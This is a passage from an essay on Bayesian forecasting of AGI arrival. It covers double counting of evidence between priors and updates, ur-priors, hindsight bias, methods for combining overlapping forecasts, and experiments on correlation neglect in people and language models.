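Davidson's thought experiment is a good model for the second step because it limits the kinds of evidence as well as the dates. Besides the yearly figures on research inputs and the news that AGI has not arrived, Davidson allows the isolated forecaster some general knowledge and common sense. The full list of admitted evidence is:

- A serious academic field with the explicit aim of building AGI began in 1956.
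- Science and engineering have produced many impressive advances over the past few centuries, and the number of researchers has grown exponentially since about 1950.
- Most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible in principle.
- AGI is an ambitious goal that would probably have a massive effect on society.
- The years of effort, the number of AI researchers and the compute behind AI systems have followed certain trends, which one can project forward.
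- Some forecasts are unreasonable on their face. For example, AGI should not be ten times as likely to arrive in 2050–2060 as in 2060–2070. Success should also be less likely in the 501st year, after 500 failures, than in the 51st year, after 50.

The excluded evidence is:

- The achievements and methods of AI research, including comparisons between AI systems and people.
- Estimates of how far along the road to AGI the field has come.
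- Estimates of the compute that AGI will need.
- Comparisons between the design of AI systems and the brain.
- AI researchers' beliefs about when AGI will arrive.
- Physical limits and theorems from computer science.

The exclusions cover even the modest observation that the systems of the time were too far from AGI for it to arrive before 2023. Davidson intended the result as a starting point. Someone who arrives at 5%, for example, can then ask whether the excluded evidence supports a higher or lower figure.

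### Where the boundary is hard to hold

The list of evidence admitted into the prior includes things nobody could have known in 1956, such as the results of the 2017 survey that Davidson uses for expert opinion. He also notes an objection that AI in 1956 was a new branch of computer science that might have turned out to be a fad. If that objection is right, calling AI a serious field in 1956 already relies on the fact that it lasted. A forecaster who later cites the field's survival as a sign of promise would be counting that fact twice.

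Some evidence enters the prior through the choice of model. The compute trials are based on the assumption that compute drives progress in AI, and Davidson acknowledges that this goes beyond what the isolated forecaster is supposed to know. The ImageNet result and the biological estimates also go beyond it. Forecasters can often measure how much such evidence matters by removing it and recalculating. Removing the biological estimates, for example, lowers the 8% to about 5%.

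Judgements about the final answer are harder to trace. Davidson sometimes adjusted his inputs because the resulting probability of AGI seemed unreasonable, and looked for inputs and outputs that he found plausible together. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but someone who knows what AI systems can do may find an output too low because of that knowledge, and then raise an input without noticing why. The forecaster should record any input changed this way, with its old value and the reason for the change.

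Davidson was more explicit about another doubt, that AGI may need many separate advances. He says he had already allowed for this when he chose 1/300. Holding the 100-year probability fixed in his model of separate achievements kept the doubt from lowering that probability a second time. A more extreme view is that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work has almost no chance of success. He accounted for that view by putting more weight on AGI being impossible.

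Economic evidence can also overlap with the prior. Davidson suggests that the steadiness of US growth over 150 years might be a reason to lower the forecast, because AGI could make growth much faster. But one of his reference classes already reflects how rarely a technology transforms work and society, so a forecaster should count only what the growth record adds to that. Models that extrapolate the growth of the world economy over much longer periods are a reason to raise the forecast, since many of them predict faster growth this century.

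### From 61% to 20%

The forecaster in the example can now go through the three ratios. Growth in AI research comes first because its place is clear. Davidson's calendar-year model gives 4.2%, and counting the growth of researcher-years raises this to 7.9%, which almost exactly doubles the odds. The forecaster's ratio of 2 does the same thing again. Removing it leaves

0.086 × 3 × 3 = 0.77

or 44%.

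The forecaster could instead have started from 4.2% and used the ratio of 2 for growth, as long as the starting point was the calendar-year figure. Both methods are valid and give nearly the same answer.

The ratio for the surveys should be smaller. Suppose that for someone who knows very little about AI, such early dates have a 60% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive by 2036 and a 20% chance if it won't. That gives the original ratio of 3. But the prior already reflects that experts consider AGI feasible and that the field is growing quickly, and early dates are less surprising in such a field even if AGI is distant. Given those facts, the probabilities might be 75% and 50%, for a ratio of 1.5.

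The same reasoning applies to recent progress. In 2021 the obvious example was GPT-3, and a growing field will probably produce some impressive systems whether or not AGI is near. Optimistic surveys also make such systems less surprising, because the experts may have seen progress coming. Suppose the probability of progress this fast, given the growth and the surveys, is 70% if AGI will arrive by 2036 and 35% otherwise. The ratio is then 2, and the final odds are

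0.086 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.26

or 20%.

| Treatment of the three facts | Combined ratio | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| All three count as new and independent | 18 | 61% |
| Growth counts only in the prior | 9 | 44% |
| The other two ratios allow for overlap | 3 | 20% |

The final step depends much more on judgement than the first correction does. Anyone can check that the 7.9% includes growth in researcher-years, but reasonable people could disagree about the ratios of 1.5 and 2. A combined ratio of 2 would give 15% and a ratio of 5 would give 30%, both far below 61%.

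The forecaster can consider the two remaining facts in either order, as long as they keep to that order. If progress comes first, its ratio might be 2.4, because the surveys have not yet made it less surprising. The surveys would then have a ratio of 1.25 given progress, and the product is again 3. Using the larger ratio for each fact, 2.4 for progress and 1.5 for the surveys, would mistakenly treat each as if it came first and give 24%.

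### Priors that nobody held

The isolated forecaster never existed, so the method requires estimating what someone would have believed without knowing particular facts. The same counterfactual method is one proposed solution to the problem of old evidence. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham credits it to work by Daniel Garber and Colin Howson in the 1980s.

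One objection is that nobody can recover those probabilities, because we can imagine a world without a given fact in many ways, and they lead to different beliefs. If GPT-3 had not existed in 2020, researchers might have tried and failed to build it, which would be a reason for pessimism about AI. Or nobody might have tried, which would be much weaker evidence. Xu's *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* questions whether we can determine either the background information in such a case or the resulting degrees of belief.

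Removing a fact can also change what a person counts as evidence. Meacham borrows Patrick Maher's example of an author who knows her work is popular and takes this as a sign that it is important. If she did not know it was popular, she would not regard popularity as a sign of importance. The counterfactual method then wrongly implies that popularity is no evidence of importance by her present standards. Similarly, a forecaster may have started to see fluent writing as a step towards AGI only after reading what GPT-3 wrote.

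Howson himself later rejected the counterfactual method. On the subjective Bayesian view, probabilities describe what a person believes. Howson argues that someone who knows about Mercury's orbit therefore can't assume that the anomaly has a probability below 1, because the reasoning would be valid but would start from a false premise. Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) reports that he confirmed he had given up subjective Bayesianism.

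A different problem arises when someone realises what a familiar fact implies. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger’s “A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence”*, argues that pretending not to know the fact can't explain the resulting change in belief, because the person had the insight while knowing it. A forecaster might know for years how fast compute is growing and only then work out how many trials this implies. That is a good reason to change the trial count, but the evidence record should show the change as a correction because no new fact prompted it.

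### Ur-priors

Meacham's preferred approach does not require anyone to reconstruct a past state of mind. An ur-prior is a set of probabilities that describes how a person should respond to any body of evidence. The person's present probability for a hypothesis H is then

P(H now) = ur-prior probability of H, given all the evidence the person now has

Whether a fact E supports a hypothesis H depends on the background information B, which an evidence record specifies. E supports H if the ur-prior probability of H given both B and E is higher than its probability given B alone.

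Philosophers disagree about what an ur-prior is. It could be the beliefs a person started out with, but people may never have had beliefs free of all evidence. Meacham finds it more promising to treat ur-priors as a person's standards for judging evidence, subject to some further rules of rationality. Davidson's 1/300 makes the most sense on Meacham's view. He chose it in 2021 as a reasonable response to a limited set of facts, and nobody needs to have believed it in 1956.

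An ur-prior also helps a forecaster correct an earlier mistake. Meacham points out that under the ordinary rule, someone who updated wrongly last year applies this year's evidence to the wrong number. With an ur-prior, the person goes back and applies all the evidence afresh. Suppose the forecaster who reached 61% learns a new fact with a conditional ratio of 1.2. Updating the 61% gives 65%, while going back to the record and applying the correct ratios gives 24%.

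Ur-priors also help with forgotten evidence. In Meacham's example, a person learns that a coin landed heads and later forgets. Under the ordinary rule, that person should stay certain of heads, because a past probability can reflect evidence the person no longer has. Similarly, a forecaster might remember believing "about 20%" but forget why. That number may already reflect the fact the forecaster is about to use, and the forecaster can't check this without a record.

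### Likelihoods that do not depend on what the forecaster knows

Whoever sets an ur-prior usually already knows the evidence. Howson's alternative avoids this problem when a theory determines how probable the evidence is. For example, astronomers had measured an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 45 arcseconds a century, give or take 5. Einstein's theory predicted 43, while the older theory made such a shift extremely improbable. These likelihoods are the same whether or not the person calculating them knows about the measurement.

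The absence of AGI works in much the same way in Davidson's model, because each possible yearly chance of success implies a definite probability of 64 failures in a row, whatever the forecaster knows. But the hypothesis "AGI by 2036" does not imply a particular probability that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 or that experts would be optimistic. The forecaster has to judge those likelihoods, so what they already know can influence them much more easily.

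Howson also shows how evidence can be built into a hypothesis. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and notes how often it lands heads. The hypothesis "the coin lands heads exactly that often, and most of the moon is made of green cheese" makes the result certain, so its likelihood ratio against an ordinary fair coin is large. But the result does not support the claim about the moon. A forecaster who writes a detailed story of AI's path to AGI after seeing the first half of that path can make the same mistake. The story fits the first half perfectly because the forecaster already knew it when writing the story. The story's prior should be low enough to reflect how many other stories the forecaster could have told.

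### Hindsight bias

Psychology experiments give good reason to distrust people's judgements of what they would have expected. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar historical event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account was compatible with four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been.

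The group without an outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while the group that had read of a British victory gave it about 57%. People also gave the other reported outcomes a higher probability when they believed those outcomes had happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

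Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied memory in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how probable various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their answers. Most students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The bias was more common after several months than after two weeks.

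These results bear most directly on likelihoods. Suppose GPT-3 now seems inevitable, so the forecaster raises the probability of it appearing from 70% to 90% if AGI will arrive by 2036, and from 35% to 75% if it won't. In this case, hindsight makes the evidence look too weak, as the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.2 and the final forecast falls from 20% to 13%.

Hindsight may also raise the remembered prior, although these experiments did not test memories of forecasts whose outcome was still unknown. A forecaster who now believes 20% might remember having started from 15% instead of 7.9%. Applying the combined ratio of 3 to that inflated prior gives 35%. The forecaster would count the evidence once in the false memory and again in the update. The two distortions may differ in size, so they can't be relied on to cancel out.

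### Priors written down before the event

The best practical response is to use a prior written down before the evidence existed. Davidson published his report on 25 March 2021, so later systems, such as those of 2026, can't have influenced his choice of 1/300. GPT-3 came out the year before the report and may have influenced it. That is one reason the 20% in the worked example is less secure than an update on later systems would be.

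Using an old forecast as the prior does not remove every overlap with later evidence. The forecast may have predicted part of what happened, as Davidson's growth projections did, and only the unexpected part should then count toward the update. Hindsight can also bias the choice of forecast. Many people published forecasts in 2021, and someone who picks the one that now looks most sensible has used later events to choose the prior. It is safer to choose by criteria that do not depend on how the forecasts turned out, such as method, or to average all the forecasts that meet a fixed standard.

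It also helps to write down likelihoods in advance. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did something close to this in a 2023 survey that asked people how certain findings would change their estimates of risk. A forecaster could write, "If AGI will arrive by 2036, there is a 60% chance that an AI system will run a small business unaided for a year by the end of 2028. If it won't, there is a 30% chance." This fixes the likelihood ratio at 2 if a system succeeds by that date and 40/70, or about 0.57, if none does. Writing down both ratios also makes it harder to count success as good evidence for AGI by 2036 but failure as no evidence against it.

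For older evidence, the next best option is to ask someone who doesn't know it, or to look for sources from the time. Davidson suggests testing his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century. The test would be fair only if the list came from documents of the period, because a modern author would find it hard to forget which technologies succeeded.

### One joint model instead

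A forecaster can also avoid separate updates by building one model of all the evidence. In the worked example, a joint model of the surveys and recent progress could be as small as this table. Each column gives the probabilities of the four combinations of survey results and progress, given everything already included in the 7.9%.

| Evidence | If AGI arrives by 2036 | If it does not | Resulting forecast |
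|---|---|---|---|
| Early survey dates and fast progress | 52.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Early survey dates only | 22.5% | 32.5% | 5.6% |
| Fast progress only | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| Neither | 17.5% | 42.5% | 3.4% |

The ratio in the first row is 52.5/17.5, or 3, which gives the same 20% as before. The table also shows what the forecaster would have concluded from other evidence. The four forecasts, weighted by the probability of each row, average 7.9%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

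The disadvantage of a joint model is its size. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and the forecaster would need a probability for nearly every one under each hypothesis. Updating in sequence needs only ten ratios, because it uses only the combination that occurred. A joint model becomes manageable when it includes the causes that link the facts. For instance, growing investment may lead to larger AI systems, which then impress the experts. The forecaster can estimate those few links and use them to calculate how much the facts overlap.

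Davidson proposes a joint model of this kind on a small scale. Instead of averaging a model based on researchers with one based on compute, a trial could be a 1% rise in

L^α × C^(1 − α)

where L is labour, C is compute and α sets their relative importance. With α = 1/2, growth of 11% a year in labour and 89% in compute combine to about 45%. Each input then affects the trial count once, through its own exponent. The forecaster would still have to choose α and a new first-trial probability, and Davidson leaves open how to estimate the latter.

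Separate updates are probably better when a published prior has clear inputs and only a few new facts matter, as in the worked example. They let a reader see which fact changed the forecast and reject one ratio without rebuilding the whole forecast. A joint model is better when many facts have common causes, or when the forecaster expects to update often. A joint model also needs a record of the evidence used, because a modeller can still use one fact to set two parameters, as the dispute over AI 2027 showed.

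Sometimes the historical prior isn't worth having. Davidson gives the example of the next iPhone, where nobody needs a base rate once Apple has announced the release date. He also thinks direct extrapolation is often better when forecasters can measure both the distance to a goal and the rate of progress, as with the number of transistors on a chip. AI forecasters in 2026 have much better measurements of progress than they had in 2021, but they still disagree about how far the measured abilities have to rise before a system counts as AGI. A joint model can use the measurements and represent that disagreement, and the historical prior can serve as a separate check on its answer.

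## Discounting for overlap that cannot be traced

An evidence record helps only when someone can say what evidence the prior reflects. When nobody can, as with the median of a survey whose respondents gave no reasons, the forecaster can report a range or apply a rough discount.

### Upper and lower bounds

To get a range, the forecaster calculates the answer once with the doubtful facts fully counted and once without them. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example knows that the 7.9% includes growth in AI research, but cannot judge how far it also includes the surveys and recent progress. Each of these two facts has a ratio of 3 considered alone. Ignoring both leaves 7.9%, and counting both in full gives

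0.086 × 3 × 3 = 0.77

or 44%. The forecaster can report "8% to 44%, depending on how much of this the prior already includes". That is a wide range, but someone who would make the same decision at 8% as at 44% needs nothing more precise. It would also have been wider, reaching 61%, if the forecaster had not traced the growth.

When doubtful facts point in opposite directions, counting all of them and counting none do not give the highest and lowest forecasts. Suppose there is a third doubtful fact, that AI systems still fail at long projects, with a ratio of 1/3. Counting all three facts gives 20% and counting none gives 7.9%, but the possible forecasts range from 2.8%, if only the unfavourable fact counts, to 44%, if only the favourable ones do.

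These bounds can fail, because a conditional likelihood ratio can fall outside the range from 1 to the standalone ratio, as in Eells's example. They are most reliable when the only worry is that whoever set the prior already knew the facts.

### Raising a likelihood ratio to a power

A forecaster who needs a single number can raise the likelihood ratio to a power w between 0 and 1. The fact counts in full at w = 1 and not at all at w = 0. At w = 0.5, a ratio of 3 becomes the square root of 3, or about 1.73. Applying the same power to both facts in the example gives these forecasts.

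| Power w | Each ratio of 3 becomes | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2.28 | 31% |
| 1 | 3 | 44% |

(The 20% in the middle row matches the earlier answer only because of the numbers chosen for the example.)

Raising each ratio to a power w keeps evenly balanced evidence balanced. With w = 1/2, ratios of 3 and 1/3 become about 1.73 and 0.58, which still cancel. Moving each ratio halfway to 1 would turn them into 2 and 2/3, which together multiply the odds by 4/3, so the forecast would rise on evenly balanced evidence. Powers also give the same answer whether the forecaster treats two facts separately or as one, because (a × b)^w = a^w × b^w.

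In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone designed a discount with the same property for online reputation systems. If Alice half trusts Bob, and Bob reports eight good dealings with a seller and two bad ones, Alice might count them as four and one. This discount allows for distrust of the person reporting the evidence, but it does not by itself fix overlap, and they warn that adding up dependent evidence still counts it twice.

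The value of w is a judgement of how much of a fact's evidential weight is new, not the probability that the fact is new. Suppose a forecaster thinks the prior is equally likely to include both facts completely or to include neither. The two possible answers are then 7.9% and 44%, which average 26%, whereas w = 0.5 gives 20%. With either method, forecasters should choose the discount before calculating the result, because it is easy to find a w that produces a number they already like.

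### Averaging forecasts that share inputs

The same idea works for whole forecasts, such as Davidson's and Cotra's, that share inputs. A weighted geometric average combines their odds as

combined odds = (first odds)^w × (second odds)^(1 − w)

The two weights, w and 1 − w, add up to 1. If both forecasts give the same odds O, the combined odds are O^w × O^(1 − w) = O, so counting the same forecast twice doesn't change the odds.

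The formula also deals with partly shared evidence. Let S be the odds that follow from everything the two forecasters have in common, and let A and B be the likelihood ratios for what each knows separately. Their forecasts have odds of S × A and S × B, and the average is

(S × A)^w × (S × B)^(1 − w) = S × A^w × B^(1 − w)

The method counts the shared evidence exactly once, even if nobody knows what it consists of. Its drawback is that it gives only partial weight to the evidence that isn't shared.

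Suppose two forecasters start from 10% and both update on the same compute figures, which have a ratio of 2. The first has further evidence with a ratio of 3 and reaches 40%. The second has different evidence with a ratio of 1.5 and reaches 25%. If the two separate pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, someone who knew all this would calculate

1/9 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 1

or 50%. Treating the two forecasters' updates as independent would count the compute figures twice and give 67%. An equally weighted geometric average gives 32%. In this case, the average leaves the odds slightly further below the right answer than double counting leaves them above it. Because the average always lies between the two forecasts, it cannot show that two people with different good reasons for 20% may together justify 36%.

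An ordinary average of the probabilities would also leave identical forecasts unchanged. The advantage of the geometric average of the odds is that, if new evidence has the same likelihood ratio for every forecaster, updating before averaging gives the same result as updating afterward. With an ordinary average, the order usually matters.

Choosing the weights still requires some knowledge of where the forecasts came from. Imagine three forecasts of 10%, all copied from one report, and a separate forecast of 40%. With equal weights for all four, the geometric average of the odds corresponds to a probability of 15%. If the three copies share half the weight, the result is 21%. A forecaster who can group forecasts by likely origin should do so, even without knowing how much the groups overlap.

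### Covariance intersection

Engineers have a well-studied version of this method called covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in 1997 for combining sensor estimates whose errors may be correlated to an unknown degree. In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) give the example of vehicles that share estimates of where other road users are. After enough exchanges, nobody can track which sensor supplied which information.

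Each estimate comes with a variance, P, which describes how uncertain it is, and 1/P is its precision. If the errors are independent, the precisions add up. Covariance intersection averages them instead:

1/P = ω/P1 + (1 − ω)/P2

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Two estimates with a variance of 4 would have a combined variance of 2 if their errors were independent, but covariance intersection leaves it at 4. If both estimates contain some common information with precision g, adding the precisions would count 2g, while the average counts g once. For normal, bell-shaped distributions, the method is exactly a weighted geometric average.

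Engineers value the method because it guarantees that the combined estimate won't understate its uncertainty, whatever the correlation, as long as neither sensor's estimate does. Forsling and colleagues simulated a truck and a car that were tracking a van and repeatedly exchanged their estimates. When the car combined the estimates as if they were independent, it became overconfident and gave too little weight to new measurements, so its estimate overshot when the van turned left. The estimate did not overshoot when the car used covariance intersection.

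The guarantee can make the method too cautious. If two estimates of a single quantity have variances of 1 and 4, the method gets the lowest variance by discarding the second estimate. Combining estimates helps more when one sensor is precise from north to south and another from east to west. Even then, in one example from Forsling and colleagues, the stated variance is twice as large as it needs to be if the errors are independent.

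A probability of AGI by 2036 is more like the single quantity, so there may be little to gain from combining two forecasts of it this way. Forecasts of different parts of the problem, such as how much compute AGI needs and how much developers can afford, are more like the two directions. The guarantee doesn't carry over, because it concerns the average squared error of a measurement, and a forecast of a one-off event has no stated error of that kind. Averaging also doesn't fix a shared mistake, since if two forecasts are both too high, their geometric average is too high as well.

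### Whether people notice a shared source

These corrections help only people who suspect an overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people notice an overlap when they have all the information they need to do so.

Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated an unknown number from several signals and earned more for accurate estimates. In one task the number was 10, and four computers produced the signals 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw all four signals. The other saw the 12 and three messages, 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of the 12 and one of the other signals. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could recover the other signals, for example by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 to get 9. The best estimate for both was the average of the original signals, 7.75. Averaging the 12 and the three messages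 gives 9.88, because the 12 then has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, even though everyone had first passed a quiz on how the messages worked. Enke and Zimmermann scored the error from 0, for the best estimate, to 1, for simply averaging the messages. Most people given overlapping messages scored close to 0 or close to 1. Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix gives the medians for several versions of the experiment, with 46 or 47 people in each.

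| Version | Median error |
|---|---|
| Four separate signals | 0.05 |
| Overlapping messages | 0.68 |
| Overlapping messages, with triple the reward | 0.65 |
| Only two computers and one overlapping message | 0.00 |
| Two computers but more overlapping messages | 0.25 |
| Separate and overlapping tasks in alternation | 0.02 |
| Hint to think carefully about what the messages contain | 0.09 |
| Hint to work out the original signals | 0.00 |

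People could evidently do the arithmetic, but they did not notice the overlap or see what to do about it. A short hint was enough to fix that. More money made them spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error. Feedback didn't help either. In a related experiment, participants traded assets and learned the true value after every round, and their median error was still 0.69.

It is more certain that the error exists than how large it is. The median for overlapping messages was 0.24 when participants could read the instructions at their own pace, and 0.39 in a version with a few other changes. The simplest version was also very easy, because the one overlapping message was itself the right answer.

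### Correction rules and language models

Many forecasters now ask language models to weigh evidence for them. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests how well the models handle reports that share a source. Each test problem has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and two sources that each issue three reports about it. Every report has a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, depending on the problem. The prompt includes all these numbers, so Bayes' theorem gives the exact probability of each state.

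Three agreeing reports from one source count as between one and three independent reports, depending on how dependent they are. They count as 3 at a dependence of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at full dependence. Someone who starts from 50% should move to 86%, 74%, 69% or 65% respectively.

Before asking any model, Shao and colleagues calculated how far several simple rules would be from the correct probability. The table gives the average squared distance, so a distance of 10 percentage points counts as 0.01.

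| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report in full | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority view once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Count every report as a fifth of a report | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

The last rule raises each report's likelihood ratio to the power w = 0.2. It does badly partly because it counts three agreeing reports as 0.6 of a report, when they should count as at least one. The right power for them would be 0.57 at a dependence of 0.3 and 0.42 at 0.6. No fixed power works in every case, because when a source's reports split two to one, the opposing reports cancel and the remaining one should get full weight. The majority rule gives it full weight, which is why it beats the earliest-report rule even though both count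 each source once.

Shao and colleagues then gave four models 2,976 problems, with and without an instruction to count only each source's earliest report. They measured separately how often the answer matched the rule and whether it moved closer to the correct probability.

| Model | Matched the rule, dependence 0 (of 744) | Improvement, dependence 0 | Improvement, dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
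| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

(Improvement is the fall in average squared distance. Luna's +0.003 is too small to distinguish from zero.)

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol were almost exactly right on nearly every problem. When the reports were independent, they followed the instruction perfectly and so discarded good evidence, which left their answers typically about 21 percentage points off. Haiku tended to give agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction hurt it when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. Luna's answers without the instruction stayed too close to the prior. It rarely matched the rule, and almost all its matches came when the rule's answer was the prior. The instruction still moved its answers in the right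 direction on average.

How much a discount helps depends on what the forecaster would do without it. Someone who already gives expert surveys less weight because they overlap with the prior will discount them twice if told to halve their effect. A gentler note telling the models to avoid both over-counting and under-counting did almost no harm to any of the four, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did when the reports were fully dependent.

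### When sources carry no labels

Participants in both experiments were told exactly how the reports overlapped, but that information is seldom available when forecasting AI. Shao and colleagues partly tested what happens without it by withholding the dependence figures and describing the dependence in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer on 319 of 998 problems, and Sol on 435. With the figures, both did so on all 998. This suggests that much of the earlier precision came from having the figures. The misses aren't necessarily errors of reasoning, because the models lacked facts that the exact answer requires.

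The hints that worked so well in Bonn pointed people to an overlap they could see and undo by doubling and subtracting, but a reader of two AI forecasts can't recover the separate evidence that way. In the closest parallel to AI forecasting, Enke and Zimmermann showed people real newspaper reports of German growth forecasts. One research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, and readers again seemed to treat the two as more independent than they were.

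Neither study tested overlap between evidence and a prior, which may be harder to notice than overlap between reports. Using a laboratory figure such as 0.68 as a discount for AI forecasts would therefore be a mistake. The general findings more likely to carry over are that people overlook shared sources even when they have the skill to correct for them, and that a fixed correction can do harm when the overlap is smaller than assumed.

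Forecasters can test a discount without knowing the overlap, using a method that Shao and colleagues recommend for practical use. On questions whose answers are now known, they compare the Brier scores of forecasts with and without the discount. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For AI, the questions might be whether a benchmark score or time horizon passed some level by a certain date. The test needs many questions because outcomes are partly luck, and the forecasts must have been made before the outcomes to avoid hindsight bias. A discount that works for benchmarks a year ahead may still be wrong for AGI by 2036, where the overlap could be quite different.

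Asking several language models for a forecast doesn't avoid the problem. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different developers. Five forecasts of 30% may therefore provide little more evidence than one, and a geometric average with weights that add up to 1 would leave the combined forecast at 30%.
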